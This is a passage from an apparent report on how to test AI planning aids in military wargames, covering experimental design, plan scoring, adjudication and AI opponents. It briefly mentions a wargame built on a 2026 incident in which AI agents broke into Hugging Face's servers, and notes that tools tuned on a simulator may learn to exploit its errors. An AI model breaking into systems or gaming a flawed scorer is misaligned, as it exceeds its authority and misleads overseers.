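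Testers often have little guidance for this comparison. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented testing practices. They identified human supervision as a problem but did not assess how to test it, partly because that depends on methods for studying people, which their review did not cover.

### When the baseline always comes first

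Henley reported that the battle managers in DASH 1 played the baseline before they had the tools. This order is practical because developers need to watch the unaided work before they can write software to help with it. But it confounds the effect of the tools with the effect of practice, as in Kass's two-day sensor exercise.

Suppose a crew with no practice takes 20 minutes to write a plan without the tool. The tool saves 5 minutes, and practice from one earlier run saves 3.

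| Order | First run | Second run | Apparent saving from the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline first | 20 minutes without the tool | 12 minutes with it | 8 minutes |
| Tool first | 15 minutes with the tool | 17 minutes without it | 2 minutes |

If every crew plays the baseline first, the tool appears to save 8 minutes. Fatigue could bias the result the other way by slowing crews in the later run. The usual remedy is counterbalancing, in which half the crews start with the tool and half without it. In this example, the two apparent savings average 5 minutes, which is the true saving.

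Counterbalancing fails if using the tool changes how people work afterwards. A crew that has seen the software suggest a satellite may think of satellites for the rest of the day. If this makes the tool-first crew another 2 minutes faster in its run without the tool, that crew shows no saving from the tool, and the average saving falls to 4 minutes. Organisers who suspect this can compare only the first runs, or use separate crews with and without the tool.

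Using separate crews brings back the risk that one group is better to begin with. Random assignment prevents organisers from giving the tool to their favourite crew, but it can't guarantee equal groups when there are few crews. If organisers randomly split six crews into two groups of three, the three best crews will end up together one time in ten. It is safer to pair crews of similar experience and toss a coin to decide which crew in each pair gets the tool.

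Another way to measure the effect of practice is to have a control crew play both runs without the tool, with the same breaks, coaching and feedback as the other crews. If the control crew cuts its time from 20 minutes to 17 while a crew that receives the tool goes from 20 to 12, the tool probably accounts for 5 of the 8 minutes saved. The feedback needs to be the same because players learn from seeing their own results, and operators in the July 2026 DASH saw measurements after every trial.

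The scenarios need balancing as well. A crew that plays the same scenario twice will remember the answers, but a similar scenario may be easier. Designers can write two scenarios and divide the crews into four groups, so that each scenario appears equally often with and without the tool, and equally often in the first and second run.

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes a medical experiment that handled this problem well. Thirty-five trauma-care providers from six hospital systems judged cases under three conditions: without AI, with an AI summary of the patient's information, and with the summary plus a recommendation. The researchers chose 12 borderline cases, six on blood transfusion and six on brain or spinal surgery. In each set, three patients needed the treatment and three did not, so a tool that always recommended treatment would have been right only half the time.

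The summary-only condition would be useful in military tests too. In DASH 3, the company behind the best tool had cleaned up the briefing data before its algorithm used them. A staff might get some of the tool's benefit from a better spreadsheet. Giving one crew the cleaned data without any recommendations would show organisers how much of the benefit came from the cleaning.

The tool also has to stay the same. During a sprint the developers rewrite it between runs, which is good for the product but means that early and late crews test different software. Richard and colleagues point out that even without a rewrite, an AI agent that stores memories from earlier sessions is no longer the system that testers first examined. Organisers can deal with both problems by freezing the code for the final comparison and clearing the agent's memory before each crew starts. If they want to know whether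 the tool improves with use, they should test that separately.

### Who should play

Students are easy to recruit and experienced battle managers are not. A tool may affect them differently, as the satellite-positioning display did in C3Fire.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public in nine countries, similar to the cadets in age and education. Participants tried to identify a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets' trust corresponded more closely than the public's to how much the advice deserved, although there were reasons to expect the cadets to rely too much on the algorithm, such as military pressure for quick decisions.

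Kahn and colleagues think military education and experience with AI may explain the result but can't prove it, since cadets differ from the public in many other ways. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and a 12-minute survey is very different from a shift in an operations centre. Still, the result suggests that an experiment with volunteers from the public could exaggerate how often officers would follow bad advice.

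Rank and years of service do not by themselves make someone an expert in the task under test. An officer with 15 years in air operations may never have planned a jamming mission. The Air Force chose unfamiliar problems for the DASH 3 operators, which probably increased the tool's apparent advantage. This choice would probably also have increased the measured augmentation, because people in the 2024 and 2026 meta-analyses gained more from AI when it was better at the task than they were.

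The Air Force's choice is defensible. Few people are experts in air, land, sea, space and cyberspace at once, so a future multi-domain crew may well consist of specialists who sometimes have to work outside their expertise. Testing the tool with such people is realistic if they are the ones who will use it.

Organisers should add a few crews of experts from each domain in the scenario and report their results separately. If 90 per cent of those crews' plans are viable without AI, the tool is mostly a substitute for training or for scarce specialists. If they also manage only 48 per cent, the time limit may be too short for anyone, or the graders may be unusually strict.

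### Why 120 plans can count as 18

The invented calculation for calm and stressful scenarios treated every plan as independent, but plans from the same crew resemble one another. For example, a crew that has misunderstood the rules of engagement will probably repeat the mistake in plan after plan.

Suppose six crews write 20 plans each. The correlation between plans from the same crew is 0.3, which means that 30 per cent of the variation in quality comes from differences between crews. Statisticians estimate the number of independent plans that would carry as much information by dividing the total by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of plans per crew and *r* is the correlation:

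120 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.3) = 120 ÷ 6.7 ≈ 18

If about half the plans are viable, the standard error is nearly 12 percentage points. An analyst who treated all 120 plans as independent would calculate less than 5 points and could easily mistake a difference between crews for an effect of the tool.

Asking the same crews for more plans hardly helps. If each crew writes 40, the total doubles to 240, but these are equivalent to only 19 independent plans, up from 18. Six crews can never provide the equivalent of more than 6 ÷ 0.3 = 20 independent plans, however many they write. Twelve crews writing 10 plans each would keep the total at the original 120 but provide the equivalent of 32 independent plans.

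Six crews give a more precise estimate of the tool's effect if each plays both with and without it. A strong crew is strong in both conditions, so subtracting one score from the other removes much of the difference between crews. Some remains because the tool may help some crews more than others. The number of crews is therefore at least as important as the number of plans.

### The best of seven tools

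When organisers test several tools and announce the winner's score, that score usually overstates how good the tool is, because the winner tends to have benefited from luck as well as ability.

Suppose seven tools each have a true 85 per cent chance of producing a viable plan, and graders score 40 independent plans from each. The tools will average 34 viable plans, but chance typically moves a score by about 5.6 percentage points in either direction. The highest of the seven scores will average about 92 to 93 per cent. In roughly one contest in twelve, the winner will have 39 or 40 viable plans, a score of at least 97.5 per cent. The average winning score rises to about 95 per cent if graders score only 20 plans from each tool, and falls to about 87 per cent if they score 400.

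DASH 3 tested six AI tools, according to Breaking Defense, and the 97 per cent figure is the best tool's score. The best of six scores may owe something to luck, but luck is very unlikely to explain the whole gap between that tool and the people. If all six tools had been no better than the human plans, at 48 per cent, the best score would have averaged only about 58 per cent on 40 plans each. However, a tool that is right 85 or 90 per cent of the time could score 97 per cent by luck, and a staff would have to do much more checking with an error rate of 15 per cent than with one of 3 per cent.

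The remedy is to choose the winner on one set of problems and then score it on a fresh set. In the example, the winning tool's score would fall back to about 85 per cent. Organisers should also publish every tool's score and compare the best tool with the best crew, not the average one.

### The Maneuver Battle Lab and its drifting tactics

The US Army's Maneuver Battle Lab at Fort Moore, Georgia, ran into several of these problems when it tested a future weapon sight in 2012. *A Hybrid Approach to Combat Simulation Experimentation* (Willis, Bayer and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment. Soldiers directed simulated forces in an attack, a search of a cordoned area and a reaction to an ambush, using current sights, a basic version of the new sight or an advanced version. The laboratory completed 52 runs, about 17 for each kind of sight.

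Both sides kept changing their tactics during the runs. The enemy players, for instance, moved more slowly to be harder to spot. The staff also adjusted the simulation six times, changing things such as the lighting and the height of windowsills. By the end, the analysts had difficulty telling what had caused the differences between the sights.

In experiments of this type, the laboratory usually tried to keep players from drifting away from their original plans. Players settled their plans in the first recorded runs and needed the experiment director's approval to change them, and the cases came up in a pseudo-random order. But soldiers find it hard to repeat a mistake on purpose. Analysts often discovered small changes only after an experiment had ended, and throwing out the affected runs left even fewer to analyze.

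The number of runs needed for statistical significance can range from 10 to more than 100, depending on how large and steady the effect is. There is therefore no general threshold, although Willis and colleagues write that 17 runs per case was close to one. More runs would not have isolated the effect of the sights in the 2012 experiment, because the tactics and the simulation were changing too.

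From 2019 the laboratory developed a hybrid method in which staffs play each case several times and improve their tactics as they learn. Technicians then write the final tactics into a script, replay it for the players and correct it until the players approve. After that, the simulation runs the script without people at least 30 times per case.

The first full use, in July 2020, compared current mortars, automated mortars, and automated mortars with a precision round. Each case had 8 runs with staff and 30 scripted runs. The runs with staff showed no significant difference in range between the two automated versions, but in the scripted runs the precision round reached significantly further. Willis and colleagues say the laboratory could have drawn the wrong conclusion from the staff runs alone.

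This is a sensible way to test a mortar. The scripted runs reduce the effect of luck, but they all repeat the tactics of one group of players. Another staff might use the precision round differently, and 3,000 repetitions of the same script would not reveal it. The 120 plans from six crews have the same problem to a lesser degree. Analysts can also make almost any small difference statistically significant by adding more runs, so they need to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter in combat.

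The hybrid method suits an AI planning tool less well, because the tool mainly affects the decisions that the script would hold constant. Experimenters could adapt the method by having many crews write plans with and without the tool, then simulating each plan 30 times. The repetitions would give a steadier estimate of each plan's quality, but how far the result applies to other staffs would still depend on the number of crews.

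### Games as experiments

A few researchers have tried to recruit more players than military laboratories can. They call their method experimental wargaming because they run the same game many times and change a single condition between groups.

The International Crisis Wargame, begun in 2018, tested how weaknesses in the computer networks that control nuclear weapons affect decisions in a crisis. Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer (2021), in *Wargaming as a Methodology*, used it to argue that wargame designers should pay more attention to repetition, control and how widely a result applies. Schneider, in *International Crisis Stability War Game*, lists 115 teams, whose players included students and people from government, the armed forces and industry. Each team made two moves. There was no opposing team and no adjudication, so an umpire's judgement could not influence the result. Schneider,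 Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, call the game "quasi-experimental". Using data from 580 players, they found that fear and uncertainty about cyber weaknesses gave teams no immediate incentive to strike first.

The SIGNAL project was closer to a laboratory experiment. In *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL*, Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues (2022) wanted to know whether new kinds of nuclear weapon, such as precise low-yield ones, make nuclear use more likely. Three players run the imaginary countries Orange, Green and Purple for five rounds. Some groups have only traditional nuclear weapons, and others have the new ones as well. Fixed rules replace human adjudicators, and the online version records every move and message. In its first campaign, the project collected 32 usable board games and 447 online games.

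This control required a very abstract game. In early tests, even a superficial resemblance to a real country changed how people played, so the designers avoided familiar coastlines and did not colour any country red. They reduced the armed forces to a few general actions, such as a naval attack or a missile strike. Letchford and colleagues call the choice between a faithful scenario and a simple one a major trade-off.

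Neither project tested an AI decision aid, but the approach would work well for testing one. Researchers could randomly assign hundreds of crews to play a short online planning game with or without the tool, which would overcome the shortage of crews. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* calls on governments and funders to support more experimental wargames, partly to learn how human-machine teams operate under pressure.

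### Testing a hypothesis or gaining insight

Many wargamers doubt that games are meant for this kind of comparison, and the argument is old. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) traces the political-military games of the 1950s at RAND, the American research organisation, to a period when its mathematicians and social scientists disagreed fiercely over how to study nuclear war.

Experiments are useful because a single game can't show what caused its result. Players differ, umpires improvise, and nobody sees what the same people would have done without the new weapon or tool. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, adds that adjudicators often work under time pressure, have their own teaching or research aims, and sometimes steer a game in the direction they want. For nuclear war, there is also hardly any other evidence. Bethany Goldblum, one of SIGNAL's researchers, told Popular Science,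 in *How a video game could help us better understand nuclear war*, that nobody wants real experimental data on nuclear use.

Defenders of games for insight answer that an experiment only tests ideas its designers already have. Their best example may be the Sigma games of 1964, in which senior figures from President Lyndon Johnson's administration played out the Vietnam War. As Jacquelyn Schneider recounted in a Hoover Institution interview, the games suggested that gradual, tit-for-tat attacks would not defeat the Viet Cong. The control team also worried about public opinion at home. The officials pursued gradual attacks anyway, and both concerns proved right. Public opinion might never have come up in a tightly controlled game that measured only the effect of one more bombing option.

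People remember Sigma because it came true. Judging how reliable such insights are would also require counting the games whose insights proved wrong, and records are often missing. In *Meta-Synthesis Framework to Understand Results across Defense Experiments, Studies, and Wargames*, Wong, Denny and colleagues (2022) found that under 12 per cent of the entries in a US military database of such events came with a report.

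The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Schneider runs experimental games but also co-wrote *Wargaming for International Relations research* (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, 2022), which advises designers to aim for realism, not prediction. Tecott finds this advice puzzling, because a game that shows why people behave as they do should also improve forecasts of what they will do, at least probabilistic ones. That argument seems right for a game that researchers repeat many times under controlled conditions, but it is much less convincing for a game played once.

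The choice of method for testing an AI decision aid depends on what the organisers want to claim. To make a causal claim, such as that the tool doubled the share of viable plans, they need a baseline, enough crews and a balanced order of play. A free-form game can still reveal unexpected uses of the tool, such as officers checking plans they have already written instead of drafting new ones. Organisers could then include that use in the next controlled comparison.

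## Scoring the plans: speed, number, viability and outcome

Someone has to decide which plans are viable before organisers can say that a tool doubled the share of viable plans. Organisers also have to decide whether viability is the right measure, because a tool that does well on one measure can do badly on another.

### Five measures

| Measure | What it captures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
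| Time to first option | How soon the staff has something to consider | It leaves out the time people need to understand the option and decide |
| Options per hour | How widely the tool searches | Near-copies count as separate options |
| Viability | How often graders think a proposal is workable and tactically sound | A tool can raise it by answering only the easy problems |
| Error rate | How often a proposal contains a mistake | Trivial and disastrous mistakes count the same |
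| Mission outcome | Whether the plan achieves its aim when someone plays it out | Luck, the opponent and later decisions also affect it |

Suppose a tool takes ten seconds to draft a plan for stopping the fast vessel, and the battle manager takes four minutes to understand it. An officer working alone might need six minutes to write a plan, but would already understand it. The tool saves just under two minutes, but measuring only the time to first option would put the saving at nearly six. A fairer measure is the time from when the report arrives until someone approves a plan.

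Counting options rewards a tool for splitting one idea into several. If a coastal battery has eight missiles and the tool lists each as a separate way to hit a vessel, it has produced eight options but only one idea. Organisers can merge options that differ only in such details, as long as they set the rule for merging before they see the results.

Viability is the share of a tool's plans that are sound, so it doesn't show how many problems the tool solved. A tool that produces one sound plan for each of only five problems out of 20 scores 100 per cent. Another that produces ten plans for every problem, seven of them sound, scores 70 per cent but solves all 20. Organisers should also report the share of problems for which the staff had at least one sound plan in time.

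Graders need to count missed problems and sort errors by their consequences, because an error rate alone doesn't measure viability. A plan with a wrong radio frequency can still be viable, and a tool that never notices a vessel makes no faulty proposal about it.

Mission outcome is the measure closest to what a commander cares about, but also the noisiest, because luck can make a good plan fail or a foolish one succeed. If two tools' plans have true success rates of 60 and 70 per cent, organisers would have to play out about 180 plans from each tool, more than most staffs could play, for the difference to be twice its standard error.

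### Reading 6,000 options

The DASH 2 figures show why the number of options can be a burden. A tool that produces 6,000 solutions to 20 problems in an hour gives the operator an average of 300 per problem. Colonel Ohlund reported 70 per cent viability to DefenseScoop, possibly for a different vendor's tool. If that rate applied here, 90 of every 300 solutions would not be viable.

An operator who spent five seconds checking each option would need 25 minutes per problem, longer than the 16 minutes or so that human staff needed to write three courses of action. Checking all 6,000 options would take 8 hours and 20 minutes. Raising viability to 90 per cent would cut the unsound options from 90 to 30 per problem, but the operator would still have to check all 300 to find them.

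Breaking Defense points out that subtle errors, such as the wrong sensor for the weather, take more expertise to correct, so five seconds is probably too short.

A sensible operator would not read the whole list. According to DefenseScoop, the tools ranked their recommendations by the commander's intent and the changing situation. Reading only the top five for each problem means 100 checks, which take about eight minutes at five seconds each. More careful checks of one minute each would take 100 minutes, longer than the experiment lasted, so the operator could read only the top three for each problem.

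Most of the 300 options therefore hardly matter, and the quality of the first few matters a great deal. Here are two invented tools:

| | Sound options among all 300 | Sound options among the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 70% | 95% |
| Tool B | 90% | 60% |

Tool B wins on overall viability, but Tool A would serve the operator better.

If the ranking were no better than random and 70 per cent of the options were sound, the first option would be unsound for 30 per cent of problems. All five of the top options would be unsound for only about one problem in 400 if the errors were independent, but they often won't be. For example, a tool that ignores cloud may put five infrared-guided weapons at the top of its list on a cloudy day, and all five will be wrong for the same reason.

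Organisers should report viability separately for the top one, three and five options, and how many unsound plans the operators approved. If 30 per cent of the plans an operator checks are unsound, and the operator rejects half of these and approves all the sound ones, about 18 per cent of the approved plans will be unsound.

### Plans that look sound and plans that work

A grader can check from a written plan that the fighter has enough fuel to reach the vessel and that the rules of engagement allow the attack. It is harder to tell what would happen if the vessel turned away or a second one appeared, so a plan can deserve a good grade for viability and still fail when carried out.

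The IFPV framework (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to write plans for an air attack and then runs them in a simulator. A language model and human experts each ranked seven of the plans on paper, and the researchers compared both rankings with the simulator's.

The language model ranked one plan fourth because it read well, but the plan came sixth in the simulator because the attackers flew into concentrated fire. The model ranked another plan sixth, but it came fourth because the escorts and the route worked better than they had seemed to on paper. The human experts' ranking matched the simulator's except that they reversed the first two plans.

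Huang and colleagues conclude that expert ranking can't fully replace simulation. One reversed pair is weak evidence for that, and seven plans are too few to show how good the experts are. It is also unclear which ranking was right about the first two plans, since the simulator is only a model. For example, an expert may know that a commander would never get permission for a certain route, a constraint the simulator doesn't include.

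Experts can also misjudge plans outside their own field. A panel of air officers may reject a jamming plan because it is unfamiliar, or approve a flawed one because nobody on the panel knows enough to see the flaw. A multi-domain plan needs graders who between them know every domain it uses.

### Rules, judgement and the dominant player

Wargamers have argued for two centuries about how to decide what a move achieves. In rigid adjudication, the umpire follows fixed rules. If a coastal battery fires at a vessel, for example, the umpire looks up the chance of a hit at that range and rolls dice. In free adjudication, the umpire decides the result from professional experience. In semi-rigid adjudication, the umpire starts from the rule but can change the result, for instance because heavy seas would make the vessel harder to hit.

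The Prussians used rigid rules to try to calculate the results of engagements. *Changing DoD's Analysis Paradigm* (Hanley, 2017) describes how semi-rigid and free methods became more popular as wargaming spread after Prussia's victories in 1866 and 1870. Rules limit the umpire's bias and make games easier to compare. *U.S. Naval Forces Europe & Africa Launches Euro-Atlantic War Game 2026* (U.S. Naval War College) describes a series that keeps the same scenarios and rule sets so that its games can be compared. But somebody has to write a rule for everything the players might do. The US Army War College's War Room warns that strict rules in teaching games can take over the lesson and detach the scenario from reality.

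Grading plans involves the same choice. A checklist with fixed points is rigid, a rubric that graders may depart from is semi-rigid, and an overall mark for tactical soundness is free. A panel can use any of these methods. In one approach, panel members independently estimate a plan's chance of success and reveal their estimates at the same time, and the panel uses the median. This keeps a senior officer from swaying the others and limits the effect of one extreme opinion.

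Wargaming specialist Stephen Downes-Martin (2013) argues in *Adjudication* that the usual wargaming methods give unreliable results on new problems, where there is little experience or data to judge by. He thinks this is mainly because designers treat the players' decisions as the game's main output and wrongly assume that adjudicators are impartial controllers. He argues that adjudicators are the dominant players, because the other players can respond only to the world that the adjudicators' rulings create. He therefore recommends studying the adjudicators' behaviour as closely as the players'.

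This argument applies strongly to AI decision aids. Few people have experience of multi-domain battles, so graders' judgments of a plan depend heavily on their assumptions about jamming, satellites or the enemy. If the graders assume that jamming rarely works, a tool that often recommends it will score badly in every scenario.

Graders may also want a particular result. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) reports the views of a working group of experienced wargamers. The group noted three conditions present in nearly all scientific fraud: the researchers thought they already knew the answer, their careers were under pressure, and nobody expected to reproduce the experiment exactly. It found all three in wargaming, though it did not take this as proof of dishonesty. It recommended an independent review board and written rules for adjudication,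 and said that a game's sponsor should not adjudicate. It also wanted the sponsor to approve the rules, which could still give the sponsor some influence over the results.

### Judging the same 378 actions again

*Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) measured how much rulings change with the method of adjudication. It used an exercise from the Long Game Project, a wargame design consultancy that Epstein founded. The exercise is about the investigation of a July 2026 incident in which AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Scripts played all seven roles, so the players' actions did not depend on the rulings. Each of the nine games had 42 actions, for a total of 378.

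Each action came with a stated chance of success and lists of points for and against it. The rulebook converted this chance into a target for a 20-sided die by subtracting the percentage from 100, dividing by 5 and adding 1, so 60 per cent gave a target of 9. Points for and against, along with the player's resources, then raised or lowered the roll. In one example, the die showed 10 and the rules gave a bonus of 2, so the action succeeded. An AI judge that was free to set its own target chose 12 and added nothing, so the same roll failed.

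Epstein kept the actions and dice rolls the same and changed only the adjudicator. Under the semi-rigid method, an AI judge started from the rulebook's target and could adjust the result for the quality of the arguments. Under the free method, the judge set the target itself. The two main judges, Anthropic's Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, each then ruled on the same actions again.

| Change | Outcomes changed, semi-rigid | Outcomes changed, free |
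|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 rules again | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro rules again | 6.1% | 13.5% |
| Gemini replaces Opus | 7.7% | 17.5% |

Epstein found that, as expected, a judge varies less when it starts from a rulebook. The difference was 13 percentage points for Opus and 7 for Gemini. Switching to another company's AI mattered less. Most of the changes in the bottom row would have happened anyway because each judge was inconsistent with itself. The switch added only about 3 points, and nine games are too few to be sure of that increase.

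A panel of four AIs, which ruled by the median, changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes. It turned 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures, so the number of successes rose by only 8, from 271 to 279, or about two percentage points. The choice of adjudicator might therefore hardly matter for a comparison of averages, but it does matter to anyone who wants to know which particular plans to trust.

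The panel gave no useful warning of which rulings were fragile. Outcomes changed about as often when its members agreed closely as when they disagreed widely. Members could say they were unsure, but none did in 1,511 rulings.

Changed rulings also affected the exercise's published findings. One finding, that a new generation of AI agents resumed its predecessors' work, depended on 15 rulings. It held in six of the nine games under the rulebook and in all nine under the panel, and the count changed whenever a judge ruled a second time. Another finding, that the players adopted a condition on releasing future agents, depended on 190 rulings. It held in all nine games in every first run and in eight in one of the repeats.

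The experiment measures consistency, not correctness, because the exercise has no right answers and no human experts have ruled on the same actions. Consistent grades can still be wrong, just as a rulebook with a bad table gives the same wrong answer every time. All 378 actions came from one exercise, and officers grading air plans could be more or less consistent than these AIs. But any organiser can use the method, since it only requires grading the same plans twice.

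Random grading errors tend to make a tool's benefit look smaller. Suppose graders get 8 per cent of their verdicts wrong at random, so that two gradings of the same plans disagree about 15 per cent of the time. If 50 per cent of a staff's plans are truly viable without a tool and 80 per cent with it, the graders will report about 50 and 75 per cent, a benefit of 25 points instead of 30. A consistent preference for one side's style of plan is more dangerous, because it can make a tool appear to help when it does not.

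### When a simulation does the scoring

Simulations can play out far more plans than people can. Philip Costello is a US Navy engineer whose group supplied models to the Naval War College's Global games. He told DVIDS, the US military's media service, that a model gives more confidence in an engagement's result than "a group of subject matter experts debating". Wargamers at the college wrote in War on the Rocks that technology has many benefits, but that more of it does not necessarily make the analysis more rigorous.

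IFPV shows both sides of the argument. Its two-dimensional simulator has bombers and fighters attack a defended command centre. The attackers follow the plan exactly, while a language model trained on earlier simulated battles predicts where they will go and directs the defence. After repeated runs, the software scores each plan:

score = *a* × success rate − *b* × losses and ammunition − *c* × departure from the planned route

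The designers choose *a*, *b* and *c*. A commander who would accept heavy losses to destroy the target would want a smaller *b*, and a different plan might then score best. Because the attackers must follow the plan exactly, the score reflects the plan and not a crew's improvisation, but it undervalues a plan that keeps aircraft in reserve for surprises.

The score also depends heavily on the simulated opponent. Huang and colleagues tested plans from the language model Qwen3-Max-Thinking in an easier scenario. The plans succeeded 7 per cent of the time against a basic opponent, 4 per cent against the specially trained one and 67 per cent against one run by GLM-5, a general-purpose language model. The 67 per cent may mean two successes in three attempts, since every average reported for GLM-5 against those plans is a multiple of one third.

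Another test changed how the opponent's prediction model had been trained. These are the success rates of two of its seven plans:

| Opponent | Plan 1 | Plan 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction model | 62% (lowest of seven) | 84% (highest) |
| Prediction model with ordinary training | 90% (highest) | 50% (lowest) |
| Prediction model trained to focus on bombers | 53% (joint lowest) | 53% (joint lowest) |

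Huang and colleagues suggest that decoys misled the ordinarily trained opponent. They prefer the bomber-focused opponent, partly because it defeats more plans. But an opponent that defeats more plans isn't necessarily more realistic, and one that defeated every plan would be useless for choosing between plans.

Errors in the simulator's physics also affect the score. In IFPV, a weapon's chance of a hit falls with distance, from a base figure at point-blank range to that figure times a constant, α, at maximum range. Suppose the base chance is 20 per cent and the designers set α at 0.5, so a shot at maximum range hits 10 per cent of the time. If one hit destroys an aircraft, an aircraft that takes five shots while flying along the edge of the defences survives 59 per cent of the time. If the true α is 0.9, each shot hits 18 per cent of the time and the aircraft's chance of survival falls to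 37 per cent.

Ten thousand runs would give a precise estimate of the wrong figure. The error would also favour some plans over others, because the simulator makes routes along the edge too safe, while a route straight over the defences, at close range, would score almost the same with either value of α. A planning tool that developers tune on the same simulator may learn to choose the edge routes for this reason.

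Large wargames now also use simulations to adjudicate. Air Combat Command describes an Air Force game that used WarMatrix, a system that combines AI with existing models but keeps human judgement central to adjudication. *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, by Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, gives the most detailed recent account. It covers Global 21, the largest wargame the Naval War College has held, which had more than 700 participants and ran for nine 20-hour days.

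Global 21 used a set of simulations called Virtual Wizard to help decide whether forces could find, locate and follow some of the ships at sea. In the college's traditional games, players write orders, experts decide the results, often overnight, and the next turn begins. The simulations took longer and sometimes needed a human decision partway through. Staff also had to check the outputs, sort out unexpected results and make the data usable for players. The organisers had a few players serve as watch officers and make tactical decisions while the models ran.

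Compton and colleagues warn that the technology can begin to determine how a game is designed. If a model takes an hour to run, designers may be tempted to make turns fit that hour. This could distort the measured benefit of an AI aid, because a staff that has to wait an hour for results gains little from planning in ten seconds and has plenty of time to find the tool's mistakes.

### A grading procedure

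Organisers can't remove judgement from grading, but they can limit its effects and let others see them. For a test of an AI planning tool, the procedure could run as follows:

1. Before the first run, write down what makes a plan viable, which errors rule it out, and how to combine the graders' verdicts.
2. Let software check fuel, range and other facts against the scenario data, and leave tactical soundness to the graders.
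3. Choose at least three graders who between them know every domain in the scenario. Exclude the tool's developers and anyone whose budget depends on the result.
4. Put all the plans into the same format, remove any sign of who or what wrote them, and shuffle them.
5. Have each grader judge every plan alone, give a reason for each verdict, and say "not sure" where appropriate.
6. Mix some plans in twice, to see how often graders disagree with themselves.
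7. Play out a random sample of the plans, including rejected ones, against more than one kind of opponent.

Even in blind grading, graders may be able to identify machine plans because they are longer or use recognisable phrases, so organisers should ask them to guess which plans came from the machine. If the guesses are much better than chance, the grading was not really blind.

The rule for combining verdicts can matter more than it appears to. Epstein's panel first took separate medians of its members' targets and adjustments. In one case, two of the four judges gave an action exactly the same chance of success once their adjustments were included, even though the panel's targets ranged from 11 to 17, which suggested strong disagreement. Taking the median of the judges' overall chances, instead of separate medians, changed the target on 307 of the 378 actions. Graders who score fuel, timing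 and risk separately should also give an overall verdict.

Organisers should publish how often the graders disagreed, but a simple percentage can make the grading look more consistent than it is. Two graders who each approve 97 per cent of plans at random will agree about 94 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the two graders actually agree on 95 per cent of plans, kappa is only about 0.14, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

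The report should also give the number of verdicts behind each conclusion, as Epstein recommends, and the graders' reasons for them. If graders rejected a dozen of the tool's plans because they doubted that jamming would work, a specialist can check whether it would, and the organisers can recalculate the score if the graders were wrong.

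## Who plays the enemy and the missing staff

To play out a staff's plans, organisers need an enemy and must decide who or what controls it. They may also be short of trained crews, and a language model can play a battle manager as easily as an enemy general. So far, there is much better evidence for using AI as the enemy than for using it in place of the crew.

### An enemy that learns the tool's habits

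Suppose a planning tool always sends the fighter along a northern route to save fuel. The enemy has one mobile missile battery, which can cover either that route or a southern one. A strike succeeds 80 per cent of the time if the battery covers the other route and 30 per cent if it covers the fighter's.

If a scripted enemy always puts its battery in the south, a tool with a predictable route succeeds 80 per cent of the time. If the enemy instead moves the battery north after watching a few strikes, that rate falls to 30 per cent. A tool that picks its route at random would succeed 55 per cent of the time wherever the battery is. The predictable tool therefore ranks first in the scripted test, although it does much worse than the random one against an enemy that learns.

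An enemy that works out how one unit's tool behaves may have worked out how every unit's does, because copies of the same software behave alike. Human crews have habits too, but these vary from crew to crew.

A reactive enemy makes a fair comparison harder because it may change between the baseline runs and the runs with the tool, as the enemy players did at the Maneuver Battle Lab. Organisers can let the enemy learn in practice games and then hold its tactics fixed for the comparison. The enemy should practise against staffs both with and without the tool, or it will be better prepared for one of them. After the comparison, organisers can let the enemy learn again and see how quickly the tool's advantage shrinks.

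### Scripts, people and two kinds of AI

| Opponent | Realism | Cost | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Follows known tactics but does not adapt | Low once someone has written it | Very good |
| Human Red team | Adapts and bluffs, but may misjudge how the real enemy thinks | High for every game | Poor, because players learn and tire |
| Reinforcement learning | Finds strong moves that no real enemy might use | High to train, low to run | Good if nobody retrains it |
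| Language model | Handles diplomacy and politics as well as combat, but makes factual mistakes | Low | Many runs, though an update can change the model |

*A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach* (Black and Darken, 2025) describes a typical scripted opponent in Atlatl, a simple combat simulation from the US Naval Postgraduate School. The opponent compares the two sides' strength to decide whether to attack or defend. Each of its units then fires at a random enemy within range or, if there is none, moves according to its distance from enemy units and towns. Analysts can easily see why such an opponent acted as it did, but *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games* (2026) points out that players who have met one before can reliably anticipate and exploit it.

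In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, such as winning. Programs trained this way now beat the best human players at some games with hidden information. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) reports that a program for the board wargame Stratego won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1 against the most decorated player in the game's history. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program for an online strategy game in seven days on four graphics processors. The program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

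Training an opponent is harder in large combat simulations. Black and Darken wrote in December 2025 that reinforcement learning had yet to outperform people or scripts there. They had more success with a hybrid, in which a learning program picks an area for three units and scripts control how they move and fight. Speed is part of the difficulty. Straka and colleagues' simulator could run more than 40 million frames a second on one processor, but detailed military models are usually far slower. An opponent trained on a simulator may learn to exploit the simulator's errors, just as a planning tool tuned on one may.

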